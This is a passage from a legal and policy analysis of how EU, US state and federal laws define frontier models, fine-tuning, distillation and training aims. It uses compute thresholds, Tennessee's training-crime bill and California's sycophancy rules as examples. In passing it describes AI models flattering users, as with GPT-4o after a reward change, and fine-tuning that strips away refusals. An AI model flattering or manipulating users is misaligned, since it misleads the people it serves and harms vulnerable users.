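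Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the compute threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong. A company would become a provider if it passed the threshold or if the review found major risks. Fine-tuning on carefully chosen industrial data would usually remain exempt, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not. They accept that a one-third threshold may be justifiable if companies must always do the review too. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, likewise suggests considering how much a modification changes the model's behavior.

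The Commission could reply that the original provider remains responsible for foreseeable risks. This is a good answer when the change is easy to predict. For example, a developer that releases its model's weights should expect someone to train away the refusals, and can include that in its risk assessment. The answer is weaker for emergent misalignment, which can surprise even the company doing the fine-tuning.

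Consequence scanning also gives the modifier an incentive to understate risks, because it would carry out the review that determines its own obligations and would avoid a good deal of work by finding no major risks. A small business would have less certainty than under a numerical threshold. Hacker and Holweg consider the burden moderate, which seems right for a company that trains a model on its own repair manuals, but a company that trains a companion chatbot for lonely people would face a much harder review.

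On balance, their criticism is persuasive for alignment training. The amount of computation is a reasonable, if rough, guide to whether a model has gained general ability, but changing what it refuses or values can take almost no computation by comparison. The one-third rule therefore exempts both the florist who adjusts a chatbot's tone, as it should, and the organization that trains one to produce hate speech. Other laws may still apply to that organization. Hacker and Holweg argue, for instance, that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer under the EU's product liability rules and may have to pay for certain kinds of harm.

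Hacker and Holweg were responding to a consultation draft, which had a second test for systemic risk. Under that test, a company that modified a model would have become a provider if its work brought the combined training total above 10²⁵ operations for the first time. Hacker and Holweg welcomed the test because it would stop companies from avoiding the rules by dividing the training among themselves. The final guidelines omit it, so a company can now add 2 × 10²⁴ operations to another company's model of 9 × 10²⁴, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, without becoming a provider under the one-third rule.

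### Mitigations as examples

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, but it does not prescribe a technique. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in a process run by the AI Office and published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signatories promise to use appropriate safety mitigations that withstand attempts to defeat them. The Code's examples include filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, and the last item on the list is other emerging mitigations.

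The list only gives examples of how to meet the duty, so a developer that replaces refusal fine-tuning with activation steering still has to show that its mitigations are appropriate. A developer that has used every method on the list has not necessarily done enough either. The drawback is that no one can tell from the examples how much mitigation a particular model needs.

The Code is also voluntary. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following it or by other means. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, notes that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. A poorly chosen example in the Code therefore does less damage than one in a statute.

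The 2026 amendments follow the same pattern. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned the supply of certain AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a system with another intended purpose if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The binding text does not name a particular safeguard, but the preamble lists "refusal training", data cleaning and output controls as possibilities. A provider cannot avoid the ban just by showing that it trained the system to refuse.

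### Who can change the wording

The Act's technical wording is spread over texts that different bodies can change:

| Text | What it covers | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(1) | The definition of an AI system | New legislation |
| Article 55 | The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk | New legislation |
| Article 51 | The presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Delegated act |
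| Annex XI | What providers must document | Delegated act under Article 53 |
| The 2025 guidelines | The Commission's reading of "infers", and the one-third rule | The Commission revises them |
| Code of Practice | Examples of mitigations | Its drafters revise it, and the Commission assesses whether it is adequate |

Article 53 lets the Commission set methods for measuring and calculating what providers report, and amend Annex XI as technology develops. The Commission could therefore define "alignment" for the purposes of the annex, or require every provider to identify the source of the judgements that shaped its model, without the legislators reopening the Act. The Parliament and the Council would have three months to object, or six if either asked for an extension. They can also revoke these powers at any time.

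Delegated acts can change only the non-essential parts of an EU law. An amendment to Annex XI changes what a provider must document. The 2021 proposal would have let the Commission use delegated acts to change which software the Act covered, a much larger decision to leave to officials.

The Commission can revise the one-third rule even more easily, because it is only guidance and the legislators have no formal veto. But the rule does not bind providers, and the Court of Justice could reject it. A company that relies on the rule knows how the Commission intends to enforce the Act today, but has less protection than a threshold in the Act would give it.

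The 2026 amendments did not change the definition in Article 3(1), the powers in Articles 51 and 53, or the text of Annex XI. The European Parliament and Council did remove the Commission's power to approve codes of practice by a formal implementing act, so the Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the codes are adequate. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the most significant change for most businesses was a delay to the rules on high-risk AI systems, the bulk of which will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028.

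The amendments also brought back a list of technologies. The new Annex XIV has codes for expert systems, search and optimization, several kinds of machine learning, and generative AI. The last code covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI" (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). This catch-all avoids arguments about similarity, and the Commission can add new codes by delegated act. The list has a much narrower purpose than the 2021 list: it identifies which technologies an outside testing body is competent to assess. A developer whose system receives the wrong code might have to find another testing body, but its legal duties would stay the same.

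## Frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI. All three use a compute threshold to define which models they cover, and it is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. They mention fine-tuning and reinforcement learning only to explain which computation counts, so a change of training method affects them much less than new dialing equipment affected the autodialer law. New York's law also defined knowledge distillation, but the state removed the definition about three months after the governor signed the law.

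### How California counts training

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

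Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the first training run and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The first run alone is below the threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model is a frontier model. If the law had mentioned only training, the developer could have argued that only the first run was training and the rest was adjustment. Accepting that argument would have exempted more models as developers came to rely more on post-training.

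The two named methods cover the most common cases, and the catch-all covers the rest. If a developer switches from reinforcement learning to DPO, the computation still counts because DPO is a kind of fine-tuning. On-policy distillation probably counts as fine-tuning too, and if a court disagreed, it could still be a material modification. Under SB 53, the court would only have to decide whether a new method materially changed the model, whereas the phrase "or other similar techniques" would require it to decide whether the method resembles an old one.

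SB 53 does not define "material", so a developer could argue that a short run to adjust a chatbot's tone should not count toward the threshold. Excluding such a run would rarely make a difference, since a run of 10²² operations uses only 0.01 percent of the threshold. Whether activation steering counts hardly matters either, because it uses so little computation.

A frontier developer must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. The company in the example therefore qualifies from the first day of pre-training if it already plans the reinforcement learning. A florist who fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model does not qualify, because the florist's own computation is tiny. The EU's one-third rule also exempts the florist, but by a different calculation.

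But if one company does the first run and an unrelated company does the reinforcement learning, neither has used more than 10²⁶ operations itself. Under a literal reading of SB 53, the result would then be a frontier model without a frontier developer, and nobody would have to report on it.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents. A developer that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The transparency report must include items such as the model's intended uses and restrictions on its use. It doesn't have to include how the developer trained the model to behave, so a developer could replace all its human judges with an AI judge without disclosing the change.

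A developer must also publish a report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Large developers set their own criteria in their frameworks for what counts as a substantial modification. An update like the one that made ChatGPT flatter its users might therefore require a new report from one company and not from another.

### Practice answers and synthetic data

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it has generated. Suppose half of the 3 × 10²⁵ operations in the example go into generating those answers and half into adjusting the weights. If only the second half counts, the total is 9.5 × 10²⁵ and the model is not a frontier model.

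SB 53 does not specify whether the computing a model uses to write answers during reinforcement learning counts, or only the computing used to adjust its weights. The better reading is that both count, because the law includes computing "for" reinforcement learning, which cannot happen without the answers, and courts are to interpret the law liberally to carry out its purposes. The developer's best reply is that writing answers is ordinary use of a model, and only adjusting the weights is training. The same disagreement could arise over an AI judge that scores each answer.

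The case for counting the computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model, is weaker. A developer might use 3 × 10²⁵ operations to have an older model write textbooks, then pre-train a new model on them. The older model writes the textbooks before the training run, and if the developer had bought the same textbooks from another company, it would have had no computation to count for them.

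A developer near the threshold could take advantage of this difference by having a model write millions of answers in advance and fine-tuning on a dataset of the best ones, instead of generating answers during reinforcement learning. For its threshold, the European Commission counts the computing used to generate answers for training, including answers the developer throws away. California could adopt the same rule with one added sentence.

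### The 2023 executive order

The number 10²⁶ comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026). The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, "generally uses self-supervision", contains "at least tens of billions of parameters" and is useful in many contexts. In self-supervision, the training data supplies its own correct answers, as when a model predicts the next word of a text. A dual-use model also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious security risk, or be easy to modify so that it would.

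The order thus combined a mechanism, a size and an outcome in its definition, and a model had to meet every condition. The size condition was the most likely to go out of date. Raters had already preferred a small InstructGPT to a far larger GPT-3, and developers can train small models to imitate large ones. A dangerous model with 8 billion parameters would have been outside the definition.

The compute threshold was a separate, temporary test that determined which companies had to report to the government, and the Secretary of Commerce could replace it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The states kept the temporary threshold and left out self-supervision and the parameter count.

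### New York's definition of distillation

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The version she signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined two kinds of frontier model. The first was a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The second was a model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model of the first kind, at a cost of more than $5 million. The bill as introduced, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*, set no minimum cost for distilled models.

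The clause addressed a weakness of compute thresholds, since distillation can give a small model much of a large one's knowledge with far less computation. But the Act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a startup that had distilled one model for $6 million had none. The clause mainly covered large laboratories that released smaller versions of their own models.

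The Act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that come with the right answers. Ordinary distillation counts as supervised learning because the smaller model learns to imitate the larger model's finished answers.

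On-policy distillation is harder to classify because the student model writes the answers itself and the teacher model supplies probabilities for each word. A regulator would call the technique supervised because those probabilities serve as the right answers. A developer would reply that the student learns from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning. Both descriptions are reasonable, and the Act did not define "supervised learning".

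Other methods fell more clearly outside the wording. If a larger model scores the student's answers and the student learns from those scores through reinforcement learning, it benefits from the larger model's output without supervised learning. Learning from a teacher the same size as the student would not count either. The definition would have lasted longer without the words "supervised learning", because the rest of it already described the relationship between the two models that concerned the legislature.

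Governor Hochul had already agreed with New York's legislature to change the Act when she signed it, so no court had to test the original wording. She wrote at the signing that the Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). City & State (2025) reports that she opened the negotiations with a proposal nearly identical to SB 53. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) describes a copy of the proposal with the original text crossed out.

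Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the original article and adopted California's definition of a frontier model word for word. This removed the minimum cost and the distillation clause, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Hochul's complaint about specificity concerned the whole bill, so it is not evidence that she objected to the distillation clause in particular. The clause probably disappeared because California's text did not have one. Matching California also appealed to companies that operate in both states. Tech:NYC, an industry group, welcomed it as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy" in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025).

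Under the new text, a distilled model is covered only if its own training uses more than 10²⁶ operations. The operations used to train the teacher do not count toward this threshold, because the developer did not apply them to the student. A student trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations is therefore not covered, however capable it is. The old definition had gaps, but it would have covered many such models made by large laboratories.

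New York improved on California in one respect. DWT points out that the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act "as needed", while California gave no agency such broad power. The department could therefore explain in a regulation whether practice answers count toward the threshold. From 2028 it can also recommend changes to the Act in its yearly report.

### Illinois and the federal bill

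Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, whose definitions and thresholds closely follow those in the other two laws, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is a yearly independent audit for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The audits begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

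In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The bill, H.R. 9925, uses the same threshold as the states but words the catch-all for later changes to a model differently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, "or other substantial modification" toward the threshold.

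This small change causes a problem because the bill elsewhere defines "substantial modification" as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that calls for a new risk assessment. Its examples include releasing a model's weights and adding a new feature. A new training method that was neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning might therefore not count, even if it used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, because it would change the model rather than its deployment. Releasing the weights would count, although it takes almost no computation.

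The definition is also circular. A substantial modification is a change to a frontier model, but the count is supposed to determine whether the model is a frontier model. The bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce set criteria for substantial modifications, but regulations cannot contradict the statute's definition. Congress could fix this by using California's "material modifications" in the count.

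The bill sets its higher tiers by spending as well as revenue. A company with little revenue can still be a "large" frontier developer if it has spent $1 billion on AI development in three years. That spending includes training, fine-tuning and modification by any method, so the total does not depend on how engineers classify a technique.

If the bill passes, it will also stop states from imposing their own obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws that impose such obligations. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026.

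| Law or bill | What makes a frontier model | Who has the most duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, counting "other material modifications" | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed in 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or distillation from such a model for more than $5 million | Developers that have spent more than $100 million on training frontier models | Replaced by the March 2026 amendments |
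| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Closely follows California | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ operations, counting "other substantial modification" | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Pending in committee in September 2026 |

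### Who can change California's definitions

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to reassess the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. The department's first report is due by January 1, 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of such reports, showed no filing as of August 2026.

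The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also consult academics, industry and the open-source community, and follow any federal definition that fits the purposes of SB 53.

But the department can only make recommendations, and the Legislature would have to pass a new bill to change a definition. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but legislators replaced that power with the department's report. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, a year after the first recommendations. The European Commission, by contrast, can change the EU's threshold without a new law.

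Elected legislators can reasonably keep the decision when a change would bring new companies under the law. But legislation is a slow way to settle a technical question, such as how to treat practice answers, that an agency could settle by regulation.

The definitions may soon matter more. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists which companies to cover as one of the decisions that will shape California's approach for years. On November 18, 2026, the state announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the same definition came to trigger mandatory standards as well as disclosure, mistakes in it would have more serious consequences.

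### The dispute over compute thresholds

The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers can tell early whether a model will exceed it. A company has to reserve chips and budget for electricity before a large training run, so it can estimate the number of operations months in advance, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. A threshold also spares universities and small businesses from proving that their models are harmless, and it applies equally to models trained with RLHF, DPO or whatever replaces them.

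A compute threshold is harder for outsiders to verify, because a developer can add up the operations it used in training, while outsiders usually have to estimate them from incomplete information about the hardware and the data.

The Center for Data Innovation objects that computation is a poor guide to ability, partly because training keeps getting more efficient. If a better method halves the computation needed for a given ability, a model that would have taken 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations takes 7.5 × 10²⁵ and no longer counts as a frontier model, although it's just as capable. Distillation can have the same effect, as can pruning, which removes the less important parts of a model.

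SB 53 counts the computation used in the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but not the computation the model uses to answer each question. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and developers can often improve the answers by letting them work for longer, so two models with the same training total can have very different abilities in practice.

The threshold can also become too broad. No model on the market had passed 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order. xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will have passed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of these may be much less capable than the best models of their day.

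These two problems need opposite corrections. Raising the threshold would keep the group of frontier models small but exempt more of the efficient and distilled ones. Lowering it would cover more of those, but also many ordinary models. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, although it calls for considering gains in efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower it.

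The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This definition would track risk more closely, but developers would be less sure in advance whether it covered their models, and they could dispute the choice of tests. The EU's presumption of systemic risk is a compromise, because a developer can rebut it by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This helps with harmless models that are over the threshold. The Commission can also designate a capable model below the threshold as having systemic risk on other grounds, a power that SB 53 does not give to any California agency.

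California's legislators recognized that SB 53's threshold could miss some dangerous models. They wrote in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A threshold is still a sensible way to choose which companies must report first, because new abilities are most likely to appear in the largest training runs. But the threshold, like the EU's one-third rule, is a poor way to find models whose behavior someone has changed.

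## Laws about what a model is trained to do

Lawmakers can also regulate the aim of training and leave the method to the developer. A Tennessee bill would have made it a crime to train AI for certain purposes. A federal purchasing rule bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into their models, and drafts of a California law covered flattery that serves to keep children chatting. Such rules still apply if a developer switches from RLHF to DPO. But enforcing them requires proving what the developer intended, and alignment training often produces behavior that nobody wanted.

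### Eight forbidden aims in Tennessee

The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 1455 / Senate Bill 1493*, introduced in December 2025, would have made it a felony to "knowingly train artificial intelligence to" do any of the following:

- encourage or support suicide
- encourage or support criminal homicide
- provide emotional support, including through open-ended conversations
- develop an emotional relationship with someone or act as a companion
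- act as a licensed health professional, or give information as if it were one
- behave so much like a person that a user would feel they could become friends
- encourage people to isolate themselves from family, friends or caregivers, or to hand over financial or other sensitive information
- simulate a human being, for instance in appearance or voice

Each was a Class A felony, the most serious of Tennessee's lettered classes. A person harmed by a violation could also have sued for $150,000 or their actual losses, plus punitive damages, and a court could have ordered the developer to stop operating the system and retrain it.

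The list treats very different aims alike. A developer that trained a chatbot to comfort a bereaved teenager and suggest calling an aunt would have faced the same charge as one that trained it to recommend suicide. About one in eight teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or mental health advice, according to a RAND study cited in *Research Plan* (2026) by TACIR, Tennessee's advisory commission on intergovernmental relations.

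To spare ordinary products, the bill excludes customer service bots, some video game characters and voice-controlled speakers from its definition of an "artificial intelligence chatbot". But the offense concerns "artificial intelligence", which the bill defines separately as almost any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Training a customer service bot with a human-sounding voice could therefore have been a felony, even though the bill would not have classed the bot as a chatbot.

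### Which methods count as training

The bill defines "train" as using "sets of data and other information" to teach an AI system to make sense of data and learn from it, so that it can later make decisions. This reliance on data sets would have excluded very little. "Sets of data" readily describes a fixed collection, like the comparisons used in DPO. With verifiable rewards or on-policy distillation, the model writes its own answers during training, but both methods still start from a set of prompts, and a court could treat the rest as "other information".

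The rest of the definition is a bigger problem, because it describes how a system gains general ability. After pre-training, a chatbot can already interpret data and make decisions. A developer that then used DPO to make it act like a devoted friend could argue that the DPO run changed the chatbot's manner without teaching it any of the abilities in the definition. A prosecutor would reply that the legislature cannot have meant to exempt the training that produces the behavior it banned. The prosecutor has the better argument, but criminal courts often resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favor.

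Some ways of producing the forbidden behavior involve no training. A company could create a companion chatbot by writing "You are Maria, the user's closest friend" in a system prompt. Activation steering is closer to training, since developers use data to find a steering vector, but adding the vector doesn't teach the model anything. The bill probably wouldn't have covered either method.

Tennessee's definition is also unusually wide in another respect. It includes developing a large language model when the developer knows that the model "will be used to teach the A.I." This fits teacher models and AI judges, so the company that built a teacher model could itself have been "training" the student. The European Commission, by contrast, lets developers leave teacher models out when they count a new model's computation.

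### What a developer would have to know

The bill does not define "knowingly". In many American criminal codes, people knowingly cause a result if they are practically certain that their conduct will cause it. Being aware of a risk and taking it anyway is recklessness, which is a lower standard.

The bill also leaves unclear what the developer has to know. In everyday speech, someone can train a dog to sit on purpose, or train it to beg without wanting to, by feeding it at the dinner table. On a narrow reading, the felony covers only developers that want the behavior or are practically certain to get it. On a broad reading, a developer only has to know that it is training a model, even if the behavior comes as a surprise. TACIR describes the offense as training an AI "in such a way as might cause one of several harms", which is closer to the broad reading and goes further than the bill's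 own words.

A court would probably choose the narrow reading. The penalty is severe, and the broad reading would make "knowingly" almost redundant, since hardly anyone trains a language model without knowing it.

But the narrow reading leaves a large gap. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on sales scripts, not knowing that this will lead it to urge lonely customers to ignore their families. The company learns of the problem from complaints, but by then the training is over, and the bill punishes training a model, not keeping it on the market. The company would risk prosecution only if it trained the model again in the same way. A customer could not have sued under the bill either, because the civil claim depended on the same offense.

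The legislature turned the bill into a study, Public Chapter 1066, and asked TACIR to work out how the risks arise from the nature of AI models and the way people use them, and which remedies would be effective and feasible. The research plan notes that even developers don't always know how a chatbot will respond to a given prompt, which is why "knowingly" is difficult to apply. The final report is due at the commission's January 2027 meeting.

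Tennessee did pass one chatbot law in the 2026 session, which forbids a chatbot from presenting itself to the public as able to serve as a qualified mental health professional. This is similar to one of the eight aims, but it concerns what users see, so nobody has to reconstruct what happened during training.

### How a model can learn to flatter by accident

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. It became much worse in GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after OpenAI's April 2025 update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the main reward signal.

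An invented example shows how little it takes. A user shares a mediocre poem, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. Suppose the main signal scores the honest answer 0.7 and the flattering one 0.5, while the signal from clicks scores them 0.4 and 0.9, because people like praise. If clicks have a weight of w in the total score and the main signal has the rest, then:

> honest answer: 0.7(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.7 − 0.3w
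>
> flattering answer: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

When clicks make up 20 percent of the score, the honest answer beats the flattering one by 0.64 to 0.58. At 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.58. The two answers tie at about 29 percent. An engineer who raised the weight from 20 to 40 percent might only have wanted to listen more to users, and the code, the data and the engineer's emails might not mention flattery at all.

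People who work on sycophancy disagree about whether to describe it as a design choice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for legislators, traces sycophancy to post-training on human feedback and quotes researchers who say that models "inadvertently prioritize data that validates the user's narrative". The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group quoted in the same analysis, calls sycophancy "a curated design choice". Both descriptions are partly right, because a company that chooses to reward approval may not have intended, or even foreseen, the flattery that follows. A law based on purpose has to specify whether it covers the choice to reward approval or only the choice to produce flattery.

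Even if the law does not depend on the training method, the available evidence also does. A rubric that gives 3 points for "makes the user feel special" is about the clearest proof of purpose there is, and a written constitution can be nearly as good. Comparisons are much weaker evidence, because 50,000 clicks show what people preferred but not why. With on-policy distillation, the only evidence of purpose may be in the records of whoever trained the teacher. A purpose test also gives developers a reason not to write down their aims, which outsiders most need to see.

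Over time, it becomes harder for a company to excuse a model's behavior by saying the behavior was a surprise. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026), an analysis of a companion bill, they asked the companies to separate decisions about revenue from decisions about model safety, and to publish the specific changes they made to training data and fine-tuning when they found such outputs. Records of those changes would help a court a great deal. A company that has read the letter knows that rewarding approval can produce flattery, but knowing only that the risk exists might prove negligence or recklessness without meeting Tennessee's standard.

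### A federal ban on intentional bias

Federal agencies apply an intent test when they buy language models. In memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), Office of Management and Budget director Russell Vought told agencies how to carry out Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025.

The order requires language models that the government buys to be truthful and politically neutral. Developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the models' outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

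Suppose a developer hires 40 people to compare answers about tax policy, and most of them favor higher taxes. The reward model learns their preference, and training passes it on to the chatbot. The developer has not intentionally encoded a political view. If it then notices the slant and retrains the chatbot toward the political middle, it has to decide deliberately where that middle lies. Under the intent test, the correction could therefore be more suspect than the original bias. The order's separate neutrality requirement avoids this problem because it applies to the model's answers, although people will disagree about which answers are neutral.

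The exception for visible judgments might benefit vendors that disclose the judgments they train into their models. A vendor that trained its model on a published constitution could argue that users can readily see the judgments behind its answers. An agency might reply that a long document on a company's website is not readily accessible to someone reading a two-line answer about taxes.

The memo's rules on disclosure depend less on intent. Every vendor must provide basic material, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and test results. Agencies that need more may ask about pre-training and post-training actions that "would impact the factuality and grounding" of the outputs. This wording covers DPO, distillation and the filtering of pre-training text, whether or not the vendor meant to affect factuality. Agencies may also ask about system prompts,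 content filters and the results of bias tests, such as those that use pairs of politically opposed prompts. Vought advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable.

In practice, enforcement may not depend much on the developer's original intent. Agencies must give their staff a way to report outputs that break the principles, and contracts should allow termination if a vendor refuses to correct a problem the agency has identified. Refusal is much easier to prove than intent, because the agency has already told the vendor what is wrong.

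The memo expires in December 2027, two years after it was issued, unless the budget director decides otherwise. The short term suits a document that mentions fine-tuning, classifiers and system prompts, because officials will have to check whether those terms still describe how vendors adapt their models.

### California's "purpose or effect"

On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which regulates companion chatbots used by children. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. Most of its new duties start on July 1, 2027.

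Drafts of the bill up to June 25 required operators, the companies that offer the chatbots, to prevent "excessively sycophantic" responses to children (CalMatters, 2026). The drafts defined a response as sycophantic if it endorsed what a user likes or wants "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", and as excessively sycophantic if it was also likely to have "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing" the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The legislators borrowed the wording about subverting or impairing from California's privacy law, which uses it to define dark patterns, meaning interfaces that manipulate people.

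The words "or effect" were included for cases like GPT-4o's. A prosecutor who could not show that a company intended flattery to keep children online could instead show that the flattery had done so. The word "purpose" covered companies that tried to keep children online with flattery and failed.

But the definition would be hard to apply. Flattery pleases people, misleads them and brings them back, and the bill gave no way to decide which of these effects was "primary". "Optimizing" normally implies intent, so a company could argue that an accidental rise in engagement did not count. Measuring the effect would require comparing children who used a more flattering version with similar children who did not, and the company would hold nearly all the data. A model can also pass a test without having the property the test is supposed to measure.

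An effect test on its own would also have covered much harmless behavior. If a child says she loves dinosaurs and the chatbot agrees that they are wonderful, she may well chat for longer. The definition therefore needed the requirement of impaired autonomy, but that was also the hardest part to apply to a single answer like this one.

### What industry and child-safety groups wanted

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that "sycophantic" was a pejorative term with a subjective definition. The coalition wanted the bill to prohibit specific, identifiable conduct instead, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, called the prohibition too vague to comply with and warned that it might violate the First Amendment. The committee's staff suggested clarifying the definition.

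Several child-safety advocates thought the bill was too weak. The Children's Advocacy Institute argued that no law protects children adequately unless it stops companies from emotionally manipulating them into coming back. CFT, a teachers' union, asked for a clear ban on "programming companion chatbots to simulate emotional intimacy, affection, or friendship" with children. The behavior the union wanted to ban is fairly easy to recognize in a transcript, even though the word "programming" suggests a purpose.

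The two sides wanted very different levels of protection, but both asked for rules about identifiable behavior, and they largely got them. The August 17 amendments removed both definitions of sycophancy, and neither came back. The enacted law requires reasonable measures to prevent certain behaviors toward children, including "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The rule on emotional support is narrower than Tennessee's, which bans giving it at all.

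The table separately applies the June draft's purpose test, its effect test, and the enacted wording to four imaginary chatbots. It leaves out the draft's further requirement of impaired autonomy.

| Case | Purpose test | Effect test | Purpose or effect | Enacted wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains for flattery to keep children chatting, and it works | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
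| A company tries the same thing, but children don't chat for longer | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered if the chatbot flatters excessively |
| A signal based on clicks produces excessive flattery by accident, and children chat for longer | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A tutor praises correct answers to help a child learn, and the child chats for longer | Not covered | Arguably covered | Arguably covered | Not covered |

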